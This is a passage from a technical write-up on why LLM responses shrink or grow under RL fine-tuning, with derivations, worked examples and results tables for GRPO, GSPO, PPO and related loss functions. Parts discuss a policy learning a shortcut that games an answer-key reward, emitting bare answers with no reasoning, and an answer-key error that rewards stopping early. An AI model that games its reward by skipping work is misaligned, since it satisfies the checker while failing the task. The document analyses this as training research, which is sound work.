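$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_0(y')\,e^{\beta r(y')}}$$

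Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model, and $\beta$ measures how strongly training has shifted the model toward higher reward. This policy also maximises expected reward minus $1/\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting model, so it is the ideal result of training with a KL penalty.

Differentiating the mean length with respect to $\beta$ gives the covariance between reward and length:

$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_\beta[L] = \mathbb{E}_\beta[rL] - \mathbb{E}_\beta[r]\,\mathbb{E}_\beta[L] = \mathrm{Cov}_\beta(r, L)$$

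For a 0-or-1 reward, let $p$ be the success rate and let $L_c$ and $L_w$ be the mean lengths of correct and wrong responses. Then $\mathbb{E}[rL] = pL_c$ and $\mathbb{E}[L] = pL_c + (1-p)L_w$, and the covariance simplifies to

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r, L) = p(1-p)(L_c - L_w)$$

The mean length therefore starts to fall if correct responses are shorter on average than wrong ones. For a given difference in length, it falls fastest when half the responses are correct.

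In an invented example with eight rollouts for one prompt, the four correct ones have 12, 15, 20 and 30 tokens, and the four wrong ones have 60, 90, 120 and 150. The overall mean is 62.1 tokens, the length gap is 19.25 − 105 = −85.75, and the initial rate of change is 0.25 × −85.75 = −21.4 tokens per unit of $\beta$. Extrapolating at this rate gives a mean of 51.4 tokens at $\beta = 0.5$. The exact values follow.

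| β | Success rate (%) | Mean length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 62.1 |
| 0.5 | 62 | 51.6 |
| 1 | 73 | 42.3 |
| 2 | 88 | 29.5 |
| 5 | 99 | 19.8 |

The mean cannot fall below 19.25 tokens, the mean length of the correct rollouts, however large $\beta$ becomes. Reweighting moves probability from wrong responses to correct ones, but it does not favor short correct responses over long ones. The 12-token and 30-token rollouts keep the same relative probability because both score 1. The mean can fall by at most $(1-p)$ times the size of the gap, or 42.9 tokens here. If the model had started at 95% correct with the same gap, the mean could have fallen by at most 4.3 tokens.

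A longer decline needs another cause, which could be a length penalty, a loss function that gives more weight to tokens in short correct responses, or generalisation across prompts. Even if the starting model never answered this question in three tokens, the policy may begin to produce bare answers here if they earn reward on other questions. If they are correct, they lower the floor. The calculation leaves out generalisation because it treats each response as a separate item with its own probability, whereas a real model uses the same weights for all of them.

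The same rule can predict an increase in length. Suppose half of a model's responses skip the reasoning and are 10 tokens long, and 20% of them are correct. The other half are 400 tokens long, and 60% of them are correct. Correct responses then average 302.5 tokens and wrong ones 140, so the gap is +162.5 tokens and the mean length rises.

### The same rule under GRPO

Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff*, derive a version of the rule for GRPO by counting tokens. When a rollout has a positive advantage, the update makes its end token more likely and also makes each of its other tokens more likely, at positions where the model might have stopped instead. A rollout with $L_i$ tokens has one end token and $L_i - 1$ others, so they define its push towards length as $A_i(L_i - 1) - A_i$. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so for $N$ rollouts the total is

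$$\Phi = \sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i L_i = N\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,(L_c - L_w)$$

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which replaces $p(1-p)$ with its square root. The sign of the predicted length change still depends only on the length gap, but prompts that the model rarely solves have more influence. The factor is twice as large at a success rate of one half, about three times as large at one in eight, and about eight times as large at one in 64. If the model solves a hard problem only by a lucky short guess, GRPO gives that guess far more weight than plain reweighting would.

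The push is −42.9 per rollout for the eight rollouts above and +79.6 per rollout for the prompt where reasoning helped. Whether length falls depends on the whole mix of prompts. A batch with equal numbers of these two would favour longer responses overall, because the positive push is larger.

Han and colleagues conclude that GRPO only amplifies the existing relation between length and correctness in the samples, and that reward hacking on length therefore does not occur. Their argument is more reassuring about useless lengthening than about shortening. Even if shorter answers are more often correct on the training prompts, training toward them can do harm on other prompts, as a later experiment with a single geometry problem shows. The derivation also counts every position equally, although a model in the middle of an equation has almost no chance of stopping. It is therefore best used to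 predict whether length will rise or fall, not by how much. It also assumes that the loss weights all tokens equally and that all rollouts finish before the token limit.

### How far to trust the forecast

Singhal and colleagues observed that answers grew longer, which fits the rule because reward and length were positively correlated in their settings.

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) found in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* that training data can affect whether responses get shorter or longer. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a vision-language model, with GSPO, a relative of GRPO that computes its probability ratio over whole responses. Response length collapsed on ViRL39K, a dataset of science questions that often involve charts and diagrams, but grew when they added DAPO-MATH-17K, a set of mathematics problems with integer answers. They attribute the difference to the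 more complex reasoning that the added problems require. This fits the rule, since such problems should make short answers fail more often, but Liu and colleagues did not measure the length gap that would confirm it. GSPO's loss is also biased towards short responses, so an answer key alone might not have caused the collapse.

The figures in *R²PO* (2026) are consistent with the rule, even though neither correct nor wrong responses became shorter during training. On the first 100 test questions of GSM8K, the starting model's correct responses averaged 211.6 tokens and its wrong ones 281.2, a gap of −69.6. After 100 steps of GRPO, the averages were 212.0 and 295.3. Reweighting can still lower the overall mean by increasing the share of correct responses. If accuracy had risen from 70% to 80%, for instance, the overall mean would have fallen from about 232 to 229 tokens. Reweighting alone could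 not lower it below about 212 tokens, which leaves plenty of room for reasoning about a school-level word problem. The length of the correct responses therefore matters as well as the gap. A gap of −70 is much more worrying if correct responses average 15 tokens than if they average 212.

Pooling all prompts can also create a length gap between correct and wrong responses that does not affect GRPO. *The Halt Vector* (2026) examined 3,000 problems with eight attempts at each. Correct answers averaged about 2,342 tokens on easy problems and 7,365 on hard ones. Suppose every response to one easy problem and one hard problem had these lengths, whether right or wrong. If the model solved the easy problem six times out of eight and the hard one twice, correct responses would average 3,598 tokens across the two problems and wrong ones 6,109. The pooled correct responses would be about 2,512 tokens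 shorter, even though the gap within each problem is zero. GRPO compares rollouts only within a prompt, so it would not push length in either direction.

In *The Halt Vector*, the model solved 56.8% of the problems in all eight attempts and 17.4% in none, so only about a quarter contributed both right and wrong responses to compare. The paper also warns, in discussing a reward for short responses, that a signal in stored samples does not guarantee that training will follow it. The warning applies equally here.

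A negative gap can accompany useful shortening. In *CodeReasoner* (2025), a model trained by GRPO on code-reasoning tasks at first tended to produce long, repetitive reasoning that exceeded the length limit. As these responses became rarer, the average length fell and the mean reward rose from 0.6 to 1.8. The wrong responses had been long because the model got stuck, so removing them did no harm.

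The forecast also goes out of date as training changes the model. In *GeometryZero* (2025), the response length of 7B models trained on geometry problems rose quickly for a few steps, fell, and then rose again. The paper attributes this to the models first learning to write out their thoughts before answering, then trimming redundant text as they optimised for accuracy. With GRPO, the 1.5B model's response length did not recover after the fall. A gap measured before training describes the starting model, and might not have predicted either the fall or the second rise.

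### One geometry problem, repeated

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* reports the clearest case of a policy learning to skip its reasoning, in experiments that trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one problem at a time. In one run, the problem asked for an angle in a figure with two parallel lines, a right angle and an angle of 130°. The model sometimes wrote only a boxed 40, and the checker gave it full reward because the answer was correct. The reward had no length term. The paper's default setup used GRPO with eight rollouts per prompt, a limit of 3,072 response tokens and a KL coefficient of 0.001.

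| Measure | Start | End (step 58) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean response length (tokens) | 510.7 | 45.7 |
| MATH-500 accuracy (%) | 65.0 | 48.4 |
| AMC accuracy (%) | 39.8 | 25.3 |
| OlympiadBench accuracy (%) | 30.7 | 21.9 |

Most of the fall in length came within the first 20 steps, and accuracy fell afterwards. On two other benchmarks, accuracy stayed near zero throughout (AIME 2024) or changed little (Minerva Math). The paper takes the earlier fall in length as evidence that length can give early warning of a damaged policy.

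That is plausible, but length may have fallen before accuracy partly because of how the two were measured. The paper does not specify which problems the length average covers. An average of 45.7 tokens would be very short for a small model that still solved nearly half of MATH-500, so the figure may describe responses to the training problem. If so, length would fall first because the model was training on that problem, while accuracy could fall only once the model had started giving short answers to other problems too.

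The run shows that training against an answer key can cause this damage without a length penalty. Rewarding bare answers to one problem damaged performance on hundreds of others, and a weak KL penalty didn't prevent it. The shortcut spread well beyond the rollouts that earned the reward, and the reweighting calculation leaves out this kind of generalisation.

Because this run repeated a single problem, it cannot show how often this happens in ordinary training. With the default batch of 128 prompts, each step would have used 1,024 rollouts of the same problem, or about 59,000 over the run. In normal training on the 7,500 problems of the MATH dataset, 58 steps make roughly one pass, and each problem gets eight rollouts. With so much repetition, even a bare answer that the model writes once in 1,000 attempts would turn up about once per step, and as the only success in its group it would be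 strongly reinforced. Most importantly, the batch had no other problems on which a bare answer would fail and push the policy back towards reasoning. The run also does not prove that the missing reasoning caused the drop in accuracy, since the same updates could have damaged the model in other ways.

Other hard problems had very different effects. The paper drew ten problems that the starting model had failed in all eight attempts and trained a separate copy of the model on each. It doesn't identify the geometry problem among them. The table orders the runs by their final MATH-500 accuracy.

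| Training problem | Training reward, start to end | MATH-500 (%) | AMC (%) | OlympiadBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 64.0 | 41.0 | 31.3 |
| No. 3 | 0.43 to 0.99 | 71.4 | 48.2 | 37.2 |
| No. 5 | 0.00 to 0.99 | 70.2 | 44.6 | 32.3 |
| No. 9 | 0.00 to 0.98 | 67.6 | 43.4 | 33.6 |
| No. 7 | 0.02 to 1.00 | 66.2 | 43.4 | 31.6 |
| No. 2 | 0.00 to 0.00 | 64.0 | 41.0 | 30.5 |
| No. 1 | 0.00 to 0.00 | 63.6 | 42.2 | 31.3 |
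| No. 10 | 0.00 to 0.00 | 62.8 | 42.2 | 31.1 |
| No. 6 | 0.00 to 0.99 | 61.8 | 28.9 | 29.8 |
| No. 8 | 0.00 to 0.98 | 59.2 | 33.7 | 29.2 |
| No. 4 | 0.02 to 1.00 | 48.0 | 31.3 | 25.7 |

The model never learned three of the problems, and those runs barely changed its MATH-500 accuracy. It learned the other seven almost perfectly, but four of those runs raised MATH-500 accuracy and three lowered it. The final training reward was nearly the same in all seven, so a trainer could not have used it to identify the three that lowered accuracy. By contrast, all 20 runs on easy or medium problems ended with MATH-500 accuracy above the starting 64.0%.

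The paper gives no response lengths for these ten runs. It reports that training on hard problems tended to lengthen responses, with more connecting words such as "therefore" and "so", while training on easy problems tended to shorten responses. The geometry run was therefore an exception among hard problems. A problem's difficulty matters less than which responses earn the reward when the model solves it.

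### A check before the run

A trainer can apply the rule to a sample of, say, 400 training prompts with 16 rollouts each. The prompt template, sampling temperature, token limit and reward program should match those planned for training, because changing any of them can alter the gap.

For each prompt $m$ with both right and wrong rollouts, the trainer computes the success rate $p_m$ and the length gap $g_m$. Prompts with only right or only wrong rollouts count as zero. The average over all $M$ prompts,

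$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sqrt{p_m(1-p_m)}\; g_m$$

is the expected push per rollout under GRPO. A clearly negative value predicts that length will fall at first. If only a quarter of the prompts have mixed results, the estimate depends on about 100 of them, and some of those gaps depend on a single correct response. Recomputing the average on random resamples of the prompts shows whether its sign is stable.

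Recomputing the average without the rollouts that hit the token limit helps identify the source of the expected fall. If the negative value disappears, the fall comes mostly from responses that never finished, as in *CodeReasoner*. If the value stays negative, the mean length of the correct rollouts gives a rough idea of how short reweighting alone could make the policy's responses.

The trainer should then count the prompts that the model solves without reasoning. Some correct rollouts in the sample may already have little or nothing before the final answer, but a shortcut that the model takes in 1% of its rollouts has only a 15% chance of appearing in a sample of 16. A more sensitive test is to add the opening answer tag to the end of the prompt, which forces the model to answer immediately, and compare its success rate with the normal one. If the two rates are close on many prompts, the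 reward does little to preserve reasoning on those prompts, whatever the current length gap. Questions with few options need particular care. In the forecasting run that ended at 9 tokens, the model had to choose between two research ideas, so even a blind guess would have been right about half the time.

Many short correct responses may be correct by luck. *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) kept the first 90% of the reasoning in correct rollouts and had the model generate the rest again. The new continuations often reached a wrong answer, and did so more often when the original rollout was shorter. A trainer can run the same test on the shortest correct rollouts in the sample. If most of the new continuations fail, training would reinforce reasoning that doesn't reliably lead to the correct answer.

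Errors in the answer key can also reward stopping early. One problem in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* asks for the total cost of a 14-day course of pills. The correct total is $574, but the key has $41, the cost for one day. A response that stops a step early therefore gets a reward of 1, and one that finishes the calculation gets 0. A quick way to find such errors is to read the prompts on which only the shortest rollouts earn a reward.

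The gap may change during training, so the trainer can repeat the whole check on an early checkpoint. Answers in the geometry run had lost most of their length by step 20, so step 5 or 10 would be a sensible time for the first repeat.

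## Checking whether the loss function shortens responses

The length-gap forecast assumes that every token counts equally in the loss. This is not true of the GRPO loss in *DeepSeekMath*, which averages over the tokens of each response before averaging over responses. Several papers attribute longer responses to this step, and one attributes length collapse to it. The averaging rule can change the forecast, and a trainer can check which rule a run uses by reading a few lines of code.

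### Dividing by response length

Leaving out the KL penalty, GRPO maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

where $L_i$ is the length of response $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the policy sampled it. The clip function keeps this ratio within $\epsilon$ of 1.

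Suppose a prompt has four rollouts, two correct ones with 50 and 500 tokens and two wrong ones with the same lengths. Their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Dividing by length gives each token of the short correct response a weight of 1/50 = 0.02, and each token of the long one 1/500 = 0.002. The alternatives are to average over all tokens in the group, as DAPO does, or to divide by a constant such as the token limit, here 3,000. (The table leaves out factors that all four rollouts share.)

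| Averaging rule | Weight per token, 50-token response | Weight per token, 500-token response | Whole 50-token response | Whole 500-token response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over sequences (GRPO) | 0.02 | 0.002 | 1 | 1 |
| Over tokens (DAPO) | 0.0036 | 0.0036 | 0.18 | 1.82 |
| Constant divisor (Dr. GRPO) | 0.00033 | 0.00033 | 0.017 | 0.17 |

Only the comparison within a row affects length, since the overall size of the weights acts much like a learning rate.

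The difference matters most at the first token, where the model either opens with its answer or starts to reason. Under sequence averaging, the short correct response reinforces its first token ten times as strongly as the long correct one does. For wrong responses, the update discourages the first token with a weight of 0.02 in the short response and 0.002 in the long one. Dividing by length therefore favours short responses among the correct ones and long responses among the wrong ones.

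### Why high accuracy alone does not shorten responses

GRPO's advantages sum to zero within a group, so the correct and wrong responses have equal total weight even when one kind outnumbers the other. If seven of eight rollouts are correct, each correct one gets +0.378 and the wrong one gets −2.646, which gives both sides a total weight of 2.65. This counts against the argument Liu, Yin and colleagues make in their work on GSPO, that high accuracy shortens responses and low accuracy lengthens them because either the correct or the wrong responses outnumber the others.

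A simple model shows what this does to length. Suppose the policy stops with the same probability $h$ at every token, so its mean length is $1/h$. Reinforcing a response of length $L$ then changes the score for stopping in proportion to $1 - hL$: the end token contributes $1-h$ and each of the other $L-1$ tokens contributes $-h$. Sequence averaging divides this by $L$, so the group's total pull towards stopping is

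$$\sum_i A_i\left(\frac{1}{L_i} - h\right) = \sum_i \frac{A_i}{L_i}$$

The term in $h$ disappears because the advantages sum to zero. For the four rollouts above, the total is 0.02 + 0.002 − 0.02 − 0.002 = 0. If correct and wrong responses have the same distribution of lengths, the pulls cancel on average at any accuracy. Liu, Yin and colleagues say that the two sides are generally balanced under GRPO and that the bias there is not very significant.

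An experiment by Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, also counts against accuracy as the deciding factor. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on three sets of four AIME problems, which it initially solved 37.5%, 25% and 16% of the time. Responses got shorter on all three sets, under both PPO and GRPO, as accuracy rose. The length gap between correct and wrong answers is a better explanation. On AIME 2024, the starting model's correct answers averaged 7,462 tokens and its wrong ones 14,269, although those averages pool different problems.

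The balance fails if the update leaves out some responses. With $h = 1/275$, the two correct responses above would alone give a pull of 0.0147 towards stopping, but they would give none under token averaging. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) accordingly predicts that GRPO will favour short responses when it trains only on correct ones and long responses when it trains only on wrong ones. *RL in Name Only* (2025) offers some evidence from a simpler fine-tuning method, which produced longer outputs when it trained on both correct and wrong responses than when it trained on correct ones alone.

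### One division, both directions

Even when the advantages balance, dividing by length can reverse the forecast. Here are two invented groups of eight rollouts, each half correct.

| | Correct lengths | Wrong lengths | Forecast with equal token weights | Forecast with division by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky guess | 10, 500, 500, 500 | 200, 200, 200, 200 | longer | shorter |
| Runaway answer | 400, 400, 400, 400 | 200, 200, 200, 3,000 | shorter | longer |

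In the group with the lucky guess, correct responses are longer on average (377.5 tokens against 200), so equal weights favour length. But dividing by length gives the 10-token guess a weight of 0.1 per token, which outweighs everything else in the group. In the group with the runaway answer, wrong responses average 900 tokens, mostly because one reached 3,000. Equal weights would penalise it heavily, but dividing by length reduces its penalty to 0.0003 per token, so the three short wrong answers dominate.

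This is why different papers can attribute opposite results to the same division by response length. The weak penalty on long mistakes lengthens responses when wrong answers tend to be long, while the strong reward for short successes shortens them when answers without reasoning are sometimes correct or when wrong answers drop out of the update. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes only the lengthening and recommends changing the loss when responses keep growing but accuracy does not improve.

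If training uses GRPO's original averaging, the check from the previous section should replace each prompt's length gap with the mean of $1/L$ over wrong responses minus the mean of $1/L$ over correct ones. A negative result predicts shorter responses. Like the original check, this predicts only the direction of the change in length, not its size.

### Dr. GRPO's constant divisor

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identified the length bias and proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") to remove it. Dr. GRPO divides each response's total loss by a constant instead of its length, and no longer divides the advantage by the group's standard deviation. The paper derives both changes from the policy gradient, the formula for how expected reward changes with the model's weights, which doesn't divide by response length or standard deviation.

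"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training: A Critical Perspective" compares GRPO with Dr. GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions from the MATH dataset with a 0-or-1 reward. Response length rose along with the reward under both losses. After the reward began to level off, length kept rising under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. Dr. GRPO also produced substantially shorter wrong responses on the test benchmarks. A comparison on a Llama-3.2-3B model with extra mathematics training gave similar results. Both experiments changed the division by response length and the division by the reward's standard deviation at the same time, so they do not isolate the effect of the length division. They also concern growth in length, so they give no direct evidence that a constant divisor prevents a collapse.

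The same problem can occur in runs that do not use GRPO. Liu, Chen and colleagues examined five open-source implementations of PPO, whose published objective sums over tokens, and found that all five, including the verl library, divided the loss by response length. They suspect the habit carried over from pretraining, where every training text has the same fixed length and the division is harmless. By 2026, Huang, Zeng and colleagues, in *Balanced Aggregation*, described token averaging as verl's default, so a trainer needs to check the installed version and its settings. The code uses sequence averaging if it computes a masked mean over each response's tokens separately.

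### GSPO and the collapse on ViRL39K

The best evidence that a loss function can cause a collapse comes from the ViRL39K experiment by Liu, Yin and colleagues. They trained the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct with both GSPO and GRPO, changing only the loss function. Response length collapsed under GSPO but grew under GRPO.

GSPO's single ratio for a whole response is the geometric mean of its token ratios:

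$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i)}\right)^{1/L_i}$$

GSPO then clips either the whole response or none of it. The exponent $1/L_i$ reappears as a factor in the gradient, so GSPO gives short responses the same extra weight per token as GRPO does. Dividing by length therefore cannot by itself explain why only one of the two losses led to a collapse.

Liu, Yin and colleagues attribute the shortening to clipping. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) sets out the clipping rule case by case. Clipping removes a correct response from the update once its ratio exceeds the upper limit, and a wrong response once its ratio falls below the lower limit. It keeps a wrong response whose ratio has risen. Liu, Yin and colleagues set the limits at 0.998 and 1.0025, following a practice called clip-higher. Because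 the lower limit is closer to 1, wrong responses reach it sooner than correct responses reach the upper limit. The remaining correct responses then dominate the update, and dividing by length gives the short ones the most weight.

*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025), which introduced GSPO, reports that it clips about a hundred times as large a share of tokens as GRPO, but also trains more efficiently. However, Liu, Yin and colleagues do not report how many correct and how many wrong responses lost their gradient, or a run with equal clipping limits on both sides, which would test the explanation directly. They give only one pair of limits, about a hundredth as wide as those common for GRPO, so it is also unclear how heavily their GRPO run was clipping.

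### How large the clipping imbalance might be

In experiments by Mao, Xiao and colleagues (2025, *Clip Your Sequences Fairly*), the logarithm of a whole response's probability ratio had a standard deviation of about $0.0304\sqrt{L}$. GSPO divides this logarithm by $L$, so the standard deviation of the result shrinks as $1/\sqrt{L}$ and short responses hit the clipping limits more often. The rough clipping rates below combine this figure with the limits from Liu, Yin and colleagues and assume a normal distribution centred on zero.

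| Response length (tokens) | Wrong responses clipped (%) | Correct responses clipped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26 | 21 |
| 300 | 13 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 1.9 | 0.5 |

The unequal limits therefore create a modest imbalance in the expected direction. The true imbalance could be larger, because training makes correct responses more likely and wrong ones less likely. It could also differ because Mao and colleagues measured text models, not a vision-language model.

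Mao and colleagues' training runs support part of the explanation. Response length was hard to increase with GSPO, especially for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, but they do not report a collapse. They also tested a version of RLOO, a related method, that clips the whole response's ratio without dividing its logarithm by $L$. This version clips long responses more often. Response length eventually exploded, and much of the added text was filler. They suggest that clipping had suppressed the penalty on long wrong answers. Length-dependent clipping thus seems able to make responses either shorter or longer.

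### Scaling the loss by length

LUSPO, the method that Liu, Yin and colleagues propose, multiplies each response's term in the GSPO objective by $L_i$. This cancels the $1/L_i$ in the gradient but does not change the clipping. In the stopping model, it would remove the pull of the two correct responses even if both wrong ones had dropped out. LUSPO keeps responses long, which is therefore evidence that dividing by $L_i$ matters, but it does not show that clipping started the collapse.

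| Model and test | Starting model (%) | GRPO (%) | GSPO (%) | LUSPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, mean of four mathematics sets | 25.5 | – | 37.3 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | 60.0 | – | 76.7 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, AIME 2025 | 57.2 | – | 59.2 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, mean of six visual sets | 39.2 | 44.0 | 43.6 | 45.6 |

The text models' responses were also longer under LUSPO: 3,940 tokens rather than 2,611 for the 7B model, and 11,014 rather than 6,757 for the 30B model. The vision-language run that collapsed scored only 0.4 points below GRPO and was still 4.4 points above the starting model.

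When Liu, Yin and colleagues added DAPO-MATH-17K questions, paired with blank images, to the training data, GSPO's responses no longer collapsed in length, but its average score on the six visual benchmarks stayed at 43.6%. LUSPO scored 2.0 points higher than GSPO when GSPO's responses collapsed and 2.3 points higher when they didn't, so most of LUSPO's advantage on these benchmarks seems to come from something other than preventing the collapse.

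The reward in these experiments gave 1 for a correct answer and 0.5 for the required format, which included reasoning tags, and it penalised overlong responses. For the vision-language model, the penalty began at 3,584 tokens and grew to 0.3 at the limit of 4,096. The penalty may have helped to start the decline, but it had no effect on responses already below 3,584 tokens. It also cannot explain the difference between GRPO and GSPO, which used the same reward.

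### What "Concise Reasoning" proves about PPO

PPO's advantages do not have to sum to zero, so accuracy can affect length more directly in PPO. PPO trains a value network to predict the final reward from the text so far. A token's advantage is the sum of the later changes in this prediction, each multiplied by $\lambda$ for every token of distance. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the difference between the final reward and the last prediction mainly affects the advantages of the last few dozen tokens.

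Fatemi and colleagues analyse a response of $T$ tokens that receives its reward $r$ only at the end. They assume that the loss averages over the response's tokens, that the prediction changes by at most $\epsilon$ from one token to the next, and that the final surprise $R$, the reward minus the last prediction, has the same sign as $r$. For $\lambda < 1$ they show that the average loss is proportional to

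$$-\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)} + O\left(\frac{\epsilon}{1-\lambda}\right)$$

The main term is positive for a wrong answer with a negative reward, and it shrinks as the response gets longer. With $R = -0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, it is 0.02 at 500 tokens and 0.002 at 5,000. For a correct answer, it is negative and has the largest magnitude when the response is short. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favours long wrong answers and short correct ones. If $\lambda = 1$, the main term no longer depends on length, but the possible error grows as the response gets longer.

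This result is too weak to establish the conclusion. It compares the size of the loss at different lengths, but an update changes the token probabilities of a sampled response, not its length. The error term also does not shrink with length. For a 5,000-token response with $R = -0.5$, the bound guarantees the sign of the loss only if the prediction changes by less than about 0.0001 per token.

Fatemi and colleagues tested the idea by using PPO to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on four OlympiadBench problems that it never solved, so every response got a reward of −0.5. The loss fell as responses grew, and the two were closely correlated. They call this direct evidence that minimising the loss drives length. But dividing by $T$ makes the loss fall when responses grow for any reason, so the correlation cannot show which caused the other. The run does show that PPO can lengthen responses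 when every answer is wrong and longer answers cannot earn more reward.

### What it proves about GRPO

For GRPO, Fatemi and colleagues hold all earlier tokens fixed and look at the end token. Making the end token less likely lowers the loss when the advantage is negative, and making it more likely does so when the advantage is positive. This is true under any of the averaging rules, but it does not establish the net effect over a whole group.

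They also compare the first tokens of two correct responses with equal advantages. When clipping is inactive, the shorter response has the larger gradient if

$$\rho_S f_S > \frac{T_S}{T_L}\,\tilde{\kappa}\,\rho_L f_L$$

where $S$ and $L$ mark the short and long responses, $f$ depends on the model's token probabilities, and $\tilde{\kappa}$ on how the model's weights affect them. For responses of 50 and 500 tokens, $T_S/T_L$ is 0.1, so the condition usually holds unless $\tilde{\kappa}$ is large.

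Fatemi and colleagues object to the argument behind Dr. GRPO because a longer response adds terms to the sum as well as increasing the divisor. They are right about the response as a whole, which has the same total weight at any length. But when they compare first tokens, the factor $T_S/T_L$ comes from the same division by length that Dr. GRPO removes, so the two papers agree more than the objection or their different proofs suggest.

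They report two ways in which GRPO fails on small sets of problems. On eight MATH problems, the policy came to solve every attempt, the advantages became zero, and progress stalled. On the four unsolvable problems, the advantages were zero from the start, and the model quickly fell to outputs of fewer than 80 tokens. (The caption of the accompanying plot refers to the *minimum* response length, so it is unclear whether typical responses became this short.)

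One suggested explanation is that short responses incur a smaller KL penalty. This seems incomplete, because a policy that still matches its starting model already has a penalty of zero, and any change increases it, so something else must have moved the policy first. Still, the result suggests that response length can change even when a batch has no reward signal.

### Averaging correct and wrong responses separately

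Huang and colleagues show that token averaging also has a side effect: it scales the total weight of a group's correct responses by their mean length, and does the same for the wrong responses. If the wrong responses are twice as long on average as the correct ones, they get twice the total weight. Dividing by a constant has the same effect. Huang and colleagues call this a bias, while Liu, Chen and colleagues regard equal token weights as the unbiased choice. They use different standards, because equal token weights follow the gradient of expected reward but do not keep the contributions of correct and wrong responses balanced in the update.

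Balanced Aggregation averages over tokens separately within the correct responses and the wrong ones, then combines the two averages in proportion to the number of responses in each set. Both sets get the same total weight, and a 10-token guess no longer outweighs three 500-token solutions. In the stopping model, the pull towards shorter responses is proportional to $1/\bar{L}_c - 1/\bar{L}_w$, where $\bar{L}_c$ and $\bar{L}_w$ are the mean lengths of correct and wrong responses. Balanced Aggregation therefore still favours shorter responses when correct responses are shorter on average than wrong ones, and favours longer responses when they are longer.

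Huang and colleagues tested the three rules within DAPO for 500 steps, with 16 rollouts per prompt. The table gives mean accuracy at the last step over six mathematics and coding benchmarks.

| Model and training data | Sequence averaging (%) | Token averaging (%) | Balanced Aggregation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 34.5 | 33.6 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 44.8 | 43.6 | 47.0 |
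| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 31.7 | 32.9 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 46.1 | 43.5 | 46.4 |

Balanced Aggregation finished first in three of the four settings, sometimes narrowly. Huang and colleagues conclude that token averaging works better when response lengths vary widely and the length gap is mild, as with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and that sequence averaging works better in the opposite case, as with Qwen3-1.7B. The final scores only partly support this, since sequence averaging also beat token averaging for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO-17k. The experiment compares accuracy and stability, and does not establish which rule best prevents a collapse.

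## Measuring length during training

The length gap and the averaging rule can predict at most the direction in which length will change, and only for the first steps of a run, so a trainer still has to measure length during training. On-policy training makes this easy because every step already generates complete responses from the current policy. A step with 128 prompts and 8 rollouts per prompt, for example, provides 1,024 responses to measure. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't generate responses as it trains. It uses fixed texts whose length does not depend on the model.

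Training libraries usually reduce these lengths to a mean, a minimum and a maximum. These summaries can hide the start of a collapse or make a harmless change look like one.

### Mean, median and low percentiles

Suppose a batch contains 95 responses of 200 tokens each and 5 rambling ones of 1,500 each. The table compares this batch with two that might follow it.

| Batch of 100 responses | Mean | Median | 5th percentile | Empty reasoning (%) |
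|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 of 200 tokens, 5 of 1,500 | 265 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Long tail gone: 100 of 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Shortcut appears: 85 of 200, 5 of 1,500, 10 of 10 | 246 | 200 | 10 | 10 |

Losing the long tail lowers the mean by a quarter, although the typical response has not changed. In the last batch, a tenth of the responses no longer contain reasoning, yet the mean falls by only 7%. The median shows neither change. The 5th percentile and the share of responses with empty reasoning both show the loss of reasoning. The minimum does too, but a single unusually short rollout among 1,024 is enough to lower it.

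Wu (2025) found a long tail of this kind in real runs. Wu trained Qwen2.5-3B, a base model, for 93 steps on MATH12k with a 0-or-1 reward, four rollouts per question and a limit of 1,500 tokens. Under all three algorithms tried (REINFORCE, GRPO and RLOO), the training and test scores stopped improving before step 30. But the text that the model generated after its boxed answer, which was often irrelevant, kept shrinking for the rest of training, even though the reward had no term for it. Most of this extra text came from a small share of extremely verbose responses, which became rarer. Responses containing code tended to be verbose, and code became rarer too.

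A trainer with only the mean would have seen length fall while the score stood still, which is also how the early part of a collapse can look. Wu could tell the difference by counting the tokens after the boxed answer separately. (This count exists only for responses that contain a box, so it leaves out any response that ran into the limit before reaching one.)

### Counting the parts separately

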